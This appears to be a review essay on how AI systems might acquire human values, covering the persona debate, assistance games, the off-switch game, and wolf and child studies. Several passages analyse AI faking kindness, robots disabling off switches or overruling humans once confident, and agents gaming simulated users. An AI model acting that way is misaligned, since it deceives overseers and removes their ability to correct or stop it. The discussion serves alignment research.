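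In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain their claim that an AI doesn't get drunk by imitating a drunk. They imagine an actress who has to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Getting drunk would make her worse at this, since she might confuse one drunk with another. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober. People often predict what an angry friend will do by becoming a little angry themselves, but this works because they have the same kind of brain as the friend, and a language model doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that a model trained only on humanity's kind utterances might move them to tears, but that its kindness still "wouldn't be real".

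The argument works for drunkenness because drunkenness impairs the actress, but kindness doesn't obviously impair anyone's predictions. In the dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players*, an optimist, Simplicia, makes this point to a pessimist, Doomimir. He answers that being nice isn't the best strategy for scoring well in training. A model of a nice person helps an AI work out which answers human raters will approve of, but he sees no reason for it to take control of the whole AI, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't take control of your brain. Simplicia objects that this assumes an agent with its own aims existed first and acquired the model as a tool, whereas a language model may contain nothing besides that model.

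Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has aims of its own. At one extreme, it is an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask, like the tentacled monster in the popular "shoggoth" image. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. Their account of how the character is chosen is compatible with both views.

Simplicia's other reply is that it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk "as long as she stays in character". If a disposition to help people governs what a system does in every situation, including when nobody is watching and helping requires a sacrifice, then the teacher has succeeded. Whether the system also feels anything may matter for other reasons, such as how people ought to treat it. This is a reasonable standard for teaching, but it is hard to show that a system meets it in every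 situation because, as Doomimir points out, a con man will repay a five-dollar loan in the hope of borrowing more.

Small loans can't separate an honest borrower from a con man, since both would repay nearly every time. Even a thousand repayments would barely change the odds. A large loan to somebody who could disappear would be more informative. The equivalent for an AI is a situation where it could gain something by dropping its kindness, and where it believed that the stakes were real and that nobody would find out. An AI that had other aims and was only performing kindness would probably drop it, while one that was actually kind would keep it. But the tester has to guess the hidden aim to offer the right temptation, and a capable performer might recognise the test. Doomimir doubts that anyone can always run such a test and survive it.

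Kindness could also fail without any hidden aim. Simplicia mentions a game-playing program that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went to the right. A model might learn to sound kind instead of learning to help. One could test for this with cases where sounding kind doesn't help, such as a user who wants praise for a business plan that will ruin him. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct the program, so this kind of failure may be easier to fix than kindness faked to serve a hidden aim.

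Marks and colleagues also looked at what models write when they aren't speaking as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, with no sign of a hidden agent. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip, it gave 88% probability to the side that would bring the Assistant a task it liked and 1% to the side that would bring a harmful one. The pretrained version had no such bias. Either the Assistant's preferences also affected what the model wrote as the user, or something other than the Assistant had preferences too.

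### Curiosity and the usefulness of people

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has a different argument for general learning, which doesn't depend on imitation. Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* contrasts the view that evolution gave the brain many specialised abilities with Cannell's view that the brain is a universal learning machine. In a long exchange with Byrnes, Cannell argued that the simplest and most important human drives are curiosity and empowerment, and that any AI with human-level abilities will need something like them. The world rarely provides a score as a video game does, so a learner needs a motive that rewards it for making progress in general.

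Cannell defines empowerment as the mutual information between a learner's actions and the future state of the world, which measures how much its choices affect what happens. A toddler who can reach two toys can reliably bring about two outcomes, which gives her one bit of empowerment. If her father will fetch any of sixteen things she asks for, she has log₂ 16, or four bits. She therefore has good reason to learn his language, find out what he responds to and notice when he is cross, even if she has no social drive.

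Byrnes doubted that curiosity would lead a learner to people. A curious learner might spend forever studying pebbles, or mentally running Rule 110, a simple procedure that generates endlessly complicated patterns. He therefore thought it would also need a drive to pay attention to humans, perhaps triggered by the sound of speech. Cannell answered that empowerment avoids this problem. It should, because running patterns in its head gives a learner no control over the world.

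They also disagreed about how much of human social life these motives explain. Cannell thought people learn to seek status because it is useful. Byrnes replied that some people care about status far more than others, partly because of their genes, which is hard to explain if they all learned to seek it because it was useful. He also pointed to revenge, which people pursue even when it wrecks their other goals. Cannell agreed that anger is innate and described revenge as planning while angry, so by the end they differed mainly over how many innate social drives there are.

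Even if Cannell is right about all of this, the toddler's four bits don't depend on her caring about her father. She has the same four if she lies to him to get him to fetch things. Once she can reach all sixteen things herself, he adds nothing, and if he sometimes locks the cupboard, he is in her way. Cannell himself said that curiosity and empowerment are enough to make an AI powerful but are completely unsafe by themselves, and that he would want to add an equivalent of empathy. He explains why a machine would attend to people and learn what they know, but not why it would adopt their aims.

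### Railton's cooperative learners

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, expects general learning to go further. He starts from language. Many researchers once thought that infants must have an innate grammar because they hear too little speech to learn one. Railton argues that they hear a great deal and learn its structure by constantly predicting what comes next, and he notes that machines have learned much of the structure of language from text by fairly generic methods. He suggests that ethics could work the same way. To predict people, a learner has to work out what they intend, believe and need, and it can use the same knowledge to tell who is being harmed and who can be trusted. (The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a related account of how people acquire norms.)

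Some of Railton's evidence comes from polls of his students at the University of Michigan about runaway trolleys. About 80% would divert a trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. A common explanation is that people recoil from using physical force on somebody. Railton added a case in which you beckon to a man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it. Beckoning involves no force, yet 60% to 70% said not to do it. In another case, you wave five workers off the track, and a sixth man who sees you wave steps onto it and dies. In that case, 70% to 90% said to wave.

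He then asked how the students would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most would trust the roommate less after the pushing or the beckoning, but not after the diverting or the waving. Railton concludes that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it, which is much the same question Marks and colleagues use to predict what a model will learn. He calls the polls suggestive because they weren't controlled experiments. They support his claim that moral judgment draws on a general understanding of people, but someone can correctly judge what a decent person would do and still not do it.

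Railton doesn't think a machine needs human emotions to close this gap. He says corporations and governments can make commitments and keep to norms without having feelings. A machine could simulate a person's point of view without reliving the experience, provided it could model that person's inner states and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals when it chose what to do. In the toy example, this weight is the 1.5 that Learner C loses when the owner is distressed. Watching people could teach a machine that the owner will be upset, but it is much less clear how watching them could raise the weight from zero to 1.5.

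One of Railton's answers is that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence may have a common root. He cites research in which psychopaths have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. But a single condition could cause both these problems and a lack of ethical sensitivity in humans without the two having to go together in a machine. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says that they can exploit a community that shares knowledge and couldn't build one. This explains why the community would want honest members, but it doesn't give a manipulative member a reason to become honest.

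Railton's other answer is to build in some dispositions from the start. "Curiosity is not enough," he writes, because an infant who refused to trust her own eyes until she had proof that they worked would never learn anything. She likewise has to trust other people before she has proof that they are reliable, and become more selective later. Railton adds a default willingness to cooperate, and cites toddlers who help strangers without being asked. He proposes giving machines similar starting points.

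A default to trust people could be just an assumption about whose information is reliable. But a default to help them is a social drive, though a more limited one than sympathy or a wish for approval, because it is a motive that concerns other people and exists before teaching begins. Railton therefore disagrees with Byrnes more about how closely a machine's social drive must resemble a human's than about whether the machine needs one.

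Experience can also overturn Railton's default. A machine with it would cooperate at first and then adjust according to how cooperation turned out. He expects it to turn out well, because a society that shares what it knows should learn more in the long run than one that exploits its members. He thinks even a superintelligent machine should see that people are worth more as partners than as servants. That depends on people continuing to contribute something the machine can't easily get without them.

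## The case for making people's wishes the goal and leaving them uncertain

Railton would give a machine a default willingness to cooperate, which bad experiences could weaken. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues would give it a single fixed aim, to satisfy a person's preferences, and leave it uncertain about what those preferences are. The machine would watch people, ask them questions and accept correction to find out what its aim requires, so it wouldn't need to want approval or feel bad when somebody cries.

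Like Learner A, Russell's machine would treat the teacher's rule about the toy as one more fact about her. But its score depends on what she wants, so this fact gives it a reason to leave the toy alone.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with an older technique that infers a person's reward function from her behavior. A robot that watched someone in the morning could use it to learn that she wants coffee. But if the robot adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help her. The paper therefore gives the robot the permanent objective of getting reward for her, and the robot gets better at this as it learns what she likes.

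Teaching is easier here than in the earlier proposals because it doesn't have to make the robot adopt the person's aims. The robot already has an aim that makes her wishes matter. Fetching coffee can remain a subgoal for this robot, so it isn't a problem if trial and error yields only subgoals, as Minsky worried.

Formally, an assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

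- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share
- a prior P₀(s, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and preference
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

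At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ, though both players know the prior. At each step, both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR over all steps t. After each human action, the robot revises its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only these probabilities and the current state.

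The human gains by teaching because a better-informed robot earns more reward for her, and the robot gains by learning because her reward is also its own, even though the reward function has no term for either teaching or learning. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

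Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expected her to ignore it would conclude that θ is below one half, 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

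A good teacher in this game therefore doesn't simply do what she would do alone, and the robot shouldn't assume that she does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a more recent paper on the theory, notes more generally that what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, and that her best strategy depends on what the robot currently believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of teaching in a simulation, in which a teacher steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find its own way to the places she valued. An "expert" teacher went straight to the best place and stayed there, while an "instructive" one also visited other good places. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations. It also did best when it expected the teacher to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it thought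 her movements were random, it learned nothing from them, and if it thought they were perfect, too many different preferences fitted the same path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games. In the larger games solved this way, the human again taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. The humans in this research were computed strategies, so although it shows that teaching would help, real people may teach less well.

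### The off switch

Russell has remarked that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would leave its off switch alone. Their robot is considering some act. It can go ahead at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for a human to allow it or press the switch.

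Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability q and −10 otherwise. Going ahead is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose also that the human judges the act correctly 80% of the time, whether it is good or bad. If the robot defers to her, she allows a good act with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so deferring is worth 8q − 2(1 − q) = 10q − 2 on average.

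| q | Going ahead | Switching off | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

When q is between 0.2 and 0.8, the robot does best by leaving the decision to the human. Below 0.2 it switches itself off, and above 0.8 it acts without her.

The robot defers because her decision is informative. At q = 0.5 her decision is worth 3, so the robot should be willing to interrupt her as long as the interruption reduces the payoff by less than that. At q = 0.7 her decision is worth only 1. If the robot believed the switch went off at random, it would have no reason to wait for it.

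If the human errs at a rate of e instead of one time in five, deferring is worth 10q − 10e, and the robot defers when q is between e and 1 − e. If she never errs, deferring is best unless the robot is already certain, which matches the general theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for a rational human. If she errs 45% of the time, the robot defers only when q is between 0.45 and 0.55. Such reluctance to defer can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

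They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the act's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C), where π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less attractive when the robot strongly expects the act to be good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that with an imperfectly rational human, the machine must still be uncertain about her preferences if it is to leave its off switch alone.

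The robot also gains nothing by tricking her into saying yes. A model trained on human ratings can score well by fooling the rater, but this robot's score depends on θ, which stays the same even if she misses a mistake.

### A helper in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft. A person has the plan for a particular house and wants to build it out of blocks. The assistant can't see the plan and has to work out what to build from the person's actions. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block (counting air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

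A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the assistant having to learn both what the person wanted and how to act on it at the same time, from a noisy score. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell of the hidden plan, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves before choosing its next move, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

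The assistant also needed simulated people to practice with. Those that built as efficiently as possible were unrealistically fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these efficient builders did worst. The best simulated person combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. It needed 245 placements and removals per house when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. Another assistant was trained first to predict what builders would do and then to imitate an expert helper, which is roughly how developers train a language model before they use human ratings. It built 3% of the house and saved the simulated person about four actions.

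Sixteen real people then each built a house four times, in random order after a practice round: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On average, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person knocked out one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

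The AssistanceZero results are good evidence that a machine can learn to infer a detailed wish from what someone does and treat a correction as information about that wish. They are weaker evidence about values, because Laidlaw and colleagues could score every block in training against a building plan, and nobody has a plan like that for a person's preferences about her life. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with a full version of training on human ratings, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

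They suggest applying the method to language models by treating messages as actions. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would know the real task, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and little reason to mislead the user. Other researchers have since moved in this direction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the user's intent is a description in ordinary language and the moves include requests, questions, answers and corrections. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant practices on requests with missing details and must choose what to ask a simulated user who may lose patience.

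### What happens once the machine is confident

In the worked example, the robot stops deferring when q passes 0.8, which can happen after two approvals. Suppose q starts at 0.5 and the human, who is right four times in five, approves the act. Bayes' rule raises q to 0.8. If she considers the same kind of act afresh and approves it again, q rises to about 0.94, and the robot will act without asking next time. If she objects anyway, q falls only to 0.8. Going ahead is then worth 6 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot overrules her. A language model might need even less teaching to reach this point, because it has already been trained on so much text about what people want.

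In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this behavior. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that works out the human's preferences from her orders and then acts on them. The two robots behave alike if her orders are always the best ones for her. If she sometimes gives poor orders, the second robot can do better for her, but only by disobeying. In their simulations, the second robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were right. They note that a driver should be able to take over from a self-driving car that is going too fast in snow, but a child shouldn't be able to switch the car to manual by accident.

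This is a good defense if the robot's confidence is justified. In the example, a robot that always deferred would forgo at most 2 points, and only when the act was certain to be good. A robot that went ahead because of a mistaken q could do up to 8 points worse than one that deferred. So a designer who wasn't sure the robot's probabilities were accurate would often prefer it to defer even at 0.95. The robot wouldn't make that choice, since it calculates with its own probabilities.

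The designer could try to keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is a problem because an advanced AI would have a great many.

Uncertainty also protects the switch only if the human is the robot's best source of information about whether the act is good. Suppose the robot could learn this with certainty from her private records, but she might mistakenly switch it off while it was reading them. If it disabled the switch, read the records and acted only if the act was good, its expected value would be 10q, compared with 10q − 2 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates it as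 one of the conditions on which the result depends.

### A wrong model of the human

The robot interprets a person's actions through a model of what she might want and how she makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues tested the effect of leaving something out of this model. Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot allowed for its owner to care about speed and cost but not noise. When she tells it to use the slow, quiet setting, no combination of preferences it can represent would make the order sensible, so it concludes that she has made a mistake. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of including extra features.

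They also propose that the robot obey the first ten orders, whatever they are, and check whether its model fits them. If it doesn't, the robot goes on obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that such a check would miss. Suppose the robot puts a good action and a bad action in the same category. It sees the human choose the good one repeatedly, concludes that it has predicted her perfectly, and then performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the check and then ignore every order to shut down.

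His main example is a mistake in a single sign. An act is really worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a faulty program in which the act is worth 2 + 52θ. This robot is properly uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human, but both possible values make the act look better than the alternative. An order to stop makes matters worse, because it suggests that θ is 1, and the faulty robot then values the act at 54 when it is really worth −50. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the human can gain in all the others.

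Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. If the designer builds the robot to shut down on command regardless of what it calculates, the human can do well again, with an expected 0.9 points. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. It would then accept shutdown if avoiding the switch reduced its reward at all, and avoid the switch if doing so increased its reward even slightly.

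The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's model is right, so these examples don't refute it. But people want an off switch mainly for when something in the machine has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the program is faulty. He thinks it is feasible to use the assistance-game framework to describe a system with no incentive to damage such a module, but none of the simple methods he tried achieves this.

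Recent work on language models contains a milder case of the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for getting information out of a simulated user. The user was so cooperative that it answered even the vaguest question with the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon did little but ask whether the user had anything else to add, which didn't work in harder cases that called for precise questions. Training the agent with a stricter simulated user fixed this. The fault was easy to notice because the conversations were so odd, but a subtler mistake about people might not show up until the system was in use.

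Some errors are in the framework itself. The off-switch analysis assumes that the human can judge the proposed act, but a powerful AI may know things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation. A machine that knows an alarm is false has reason to expect her to shut it down by mistake, and she may not be able to tell it from a machine that is ignoring a real alarm.

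The standard game also holds θ fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round, but the sequence is set before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. A real assistant could persuade its user to want whatever was easiest to provide.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. Someone may value her family and her work without having any rate at which she would trade one for the other. The robot in the office-supplies game would still try to estimate her θ, and might become very confident about a number that doesn't exist. The mathematics can accommodate some of this. Benavoli and colleagues extend their off-switch analysis to people who can't rank every pair of outcomes, but designers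 have to know in advance that they need the extension.

### The aim still has to come from somewhere

Uncertainty alone produces none of the good behavior in these models. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips might be very unsure how to make as many as possible, and might study people closely to find out, but it still wouldn't care whether people wanted paperclips. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that an assistance game differs from an ordinary signaling game in that the machine aims to maximize the human's utility. This aim is built into the model rather than learned during the game.

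The aim is therefore a base drive and a social one, like Railton's default to help people. Russell and his colleagues agree with Byrnes that an AI needs a drive of this kind before people can teach it, but they disagree with him about how much of human nature that drive has to include.

Making people's wishes the machine's goal, and leaving it uncertain what they are, requires a much shorter list of built-in drives. Designers wouldn't have to copy human social instincts and then try to remove the rage and schadenfreude. They also wouldn't have to write down what people value, since the machine would learn that, as in the example of the thousand customs. But they would still have to specify what counts as a person, and which of a person's wishes count when she is drunk, misinformed or under pressure, so the grounding problem remains.

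They would also have to decide whose wishes matter. A robot that served only its owner would take another child's toy if the owner wanted it, whereas Learner C would not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human in their game could stand for the whole human race, but the robot would then need a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

Small changes to how an assistant is scored can greatly change what it aims for. While trying to fix the standard method in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed or removed itself. This made it slightly more helpful, but they warned that the change could be dangerous, because the assistant could now score higher by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself. They could see this flaw in the Minecraft scoring formula, but it could be much harder to find if the score came from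 a second language model's judgment of a conversation.

Even a correct score doesn't guarantee that the trained network has the intended aim. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero on houses it had never seen, but only on houses. An assistant that had learned to serve the builder would do about as well on this test as one that had learned to finish houses the way builders usually like. The two would act differently if a builder decided halfway through to leave the house as a ruin.

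## Whether children and animals learn from people without social motives

Much of the argument so far depends on claims about children and animals, such as Byrnes's remark about lovingly raised wolves. If teaching requires a social drive, a pupil with a weak social drive should learn less from people, or should learn their knowledge without adopting their goals. Nobody has raised a child with no social drives, so the evidence comes from comparisons of wolves with dogs and from studies of children whose social motives are weak or appear to be.

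### Wolves raised like dogs

Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2003), in *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, raised wolf puppies in family homes from the age of four days, with people present around the clock. At three months the wolves moved to a farm, where the people who had raised them kept visiting. Nine wolves and nine pet dogs from puppy classes learned equally quickly to get meat out of a bin and to pull it out of a cage by a rope. The experimenters then secretly fastened the lid or the rope and watched for two minutes. In the bin test, five of seven dogs and two of seven wolves looked at a person. In the rope test, seven of nine dogs and two of seven wolves did.

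Miklósi and colleagues inferred that dogs are genetically predisposed to look at people, and that this led to their more elaborate communication with us. But the samples were very small, and the dogs were ordinary pets whose upbringing was similar to the wolves' but not the same.

Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, made a better comparison by testing 15 wolves and 14 dogs that a research centre had raised in the same way from birth, along with 19 pet dogs from Vienna and 11 free-ranging dogs from Indian streets. Each animal overturned a container three times to get food, then had three minutes with a container screwed to its board. All 44 dogs and 11 of the wolves looked at a person at some point. Three of the other four wolves spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds working on the container. Among the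 animals that looked, wolves looked less often and more briefly, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how long each animal had kept trying. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues therefore think the two species differ mainly in persistence, though the tasks weren't quite identical because the wolves' container was steel and the dogs' was plastic. Dog breeds vary in a similar way. Maglieri, Prato-Previde and colleagues (2019), in *Wolf-like or dog-like?*, found that Czechoslovakian Wolfdogs looked at people less than Labradors did, but not less than German Shepherds, which also kept working at the apparatus.

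Adjusting for persistence could hide a real social difference if dogs give up early because they expect somebody to help. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?* by varying who was there. Twenty pet dogs tried to open a fixed container in the presence of a person, a life-size cardboard figure of a man, a plain piece of cardboard, or nobody. A dog that gives up to ask for help should give up sooner when a person is there, but the dogs tried for about as long in every condition. Free-ranging dogs in Morocco, which had no experience of people helping them get food, were about as persistent as the pets. The pets looked at the person longer and more often than at the cardboard, so people attracted their attention even if the dogs weren't asking for help. The person looked at her phone throughout the test, which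 may not have encouraged the dogs to ask.

Persistence doesn't easily explain some other differences. Salomons, Smith and colleagues tested 44 dog and 37 wolf puppies between five and eighteen weeks old in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs* (2021). According to Scientific American, the dog puppies were 30 times more likely than the wolf puppies to approach a stranger and twice as likely to follow a pointing finger to a treat, although they had spent far less time with people. Salomons and colleagues found that the two species performed similarly on memory and self-control tasks with no social element.

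Wolves can learn from people. Miklósi and colleagues had a person show four wolves which of two bowls held meat. All four chose correctly when she touched the bowl, and two did when her finger came within ten centimetres of it. Only one learned to follow her pointing when her finger was half a metre from the bowl. The wolves had often seen hands deliver food, so simple association could explain their success with the easier gestures. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, eight-week-old wolves struggled, bit the handler and were slow to make eye contact. Yet those that completed the test followed a simple pointing gesture as successfully as dogs of the same age. At four months, dogs did markedly better than wolves with a harder gesture.

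An inherited interest in people therefore seems to affect how readily an animal attends to them more than it affects what the animal can learn once it does. These experiments don't measure adoption, because a dog that follows a finger to a piece of meat already wants the meat.

Wolves are also a poor model of a pupil without social drives, because they raise their young, hunt and defend territory together. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* argues that dogs' cooperation with people grew out of abilities that wolves already had. Range and Virányi (2015), in *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, suggest that dogs may differ only in how easily they accept humans as social partners. If so, a teachable machine would need a social drive directed at people, since a machine with a wolf's social instincts might care mostly about other machines.

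### Children low in guilt and empathy

Some children show little guilt, emotion or concern for other people's feelings. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits. Children who have both these traits and serious behavior problems are the nearest human equivalent of Learner A, which had no social drive.

In *The treatment of conduct problems in children with callous-unemotional traits* (2005), the psychologists David Hawes and Mark Dadds followed 56 boys, aged about six on average, whose parents took a course in managing their behavior. The parents first learned to reward good behavior, then to use time-out, in which an adult briefly removes a misbehaving child from play and attention. Boys with callous-unemotional traits improved about as much as the others in the reward phase, but time-out upset them less and worked less well on them. They also had worse outcomes six months later.

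Fleming, Neo and Briggs, who ran a later trial of parent training, describe the common explanation that these children are fearless and insensitive to punishment, so time-out bothers them less. But time-out consists largely of losing other people's company and attention, and a child who cares little about people would mind that less too. The result can't show whether the children are indifferent to punishment in general or to people in particular.

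A pupil with little concern for others can still be taught, because reward works on anyone who wants something. Suppose taking the toy is worth 1 to Learner A, and an adult offers A a sticker worth 1.5 for leaving it alone. A leaves the toy, but takes it if the stickers run out, or if A can take it unseen and still collect the sticker. The adult has changed what A does, but A values the toy as much as before and cares no more about the owner's feelings.

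A reduction in the callous-unemotional traits themselves would be more significant, because it might mean that the child had begun to care. Hawes and Dadds, in *Stability and malleability of callous-unemotional traits during treatment for childhood conduct problems*, report that scores for these traits fell in some boys after parent training, though they had expected the traits to be highly stable. Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, describe a pilot of a treatment designed for such children. Parents practised warmth, relied more on rewards than on punishment, and learned to help the child notice when others were sad or afraid. According to Open Forum's *New therapy helps troubled children develop empathy*, conduct problems and callous traits decreased and empathy increased. But this was an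 open trial with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the treatment caused these changes.

Warm parents may also have less callous children because of shared genes. *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hyde et al., 2016) largely avoids this problem by studying adopted children, in 561 families. Children whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behavior showed more callous-unemotional behavior at 27 months, despite little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother gave the child a lot of positive reinforcement at 18 months. The adoptive mother was not genetically related to the child, so this looks like an effect of upbringing, although an easier toddler may also attract more praise.

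These findings are evidence that a child's level of concern can change, but they don't show that warmth can create concern where there was none. Praise and affection can influence a child only if they matter to him at least a little, and they may still matter to a child rated as callous. Studies of this kind also often rely on parents' ratings, and a parent who has just learned to be warmer may judge the child more kindly. *Callous-Unemotional Traits and the Treatment of Conduct Problems in Childhood and Adolescence*, a review by Hawes, Price and Dadds (2014), describes the research on treatment as surprisingly limited and its findings as mixed.

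### Fearful and fearless children

Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, found that different children develop a conscience in different ways. In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997), she followed about a hundred children from toddlerhood to age five. She measured how fearful each toddler was, how the mother disciplined the child, and how secure and responsive their relationship was. She later tested the children's conscience, in part by checking whether they followed rules when no adult was present.

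Among the fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience. Kochanska argues that a mild reprimand makes such a child uneasy enough to take in the message, whereas a harsh one would overwhelm him. Among the fearless children, gentle discipline made little difference, presumably because it didn't make them uneasy. For them, a secure, warm relationship with the mother predicted a stronger conscience.

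A child's behavior when alone is better evidence that he has adopted a rule than anything in the wolf studies, because Learner B would break the rule when alone. The child may still imagine his mother's face, though, as Byrnes points out. Both of Kochanska's routes also depend on the child caring about what happens between him and his mother, much as Minsky's theory of imprimers would predict. Her results therefore support the view that social motives matter to conscience in humans, and suggest that more than one such motive will do. However, these results are correlations, and the genes that most mothers share with their children may explain part of them.

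### Why children copy pointless steps

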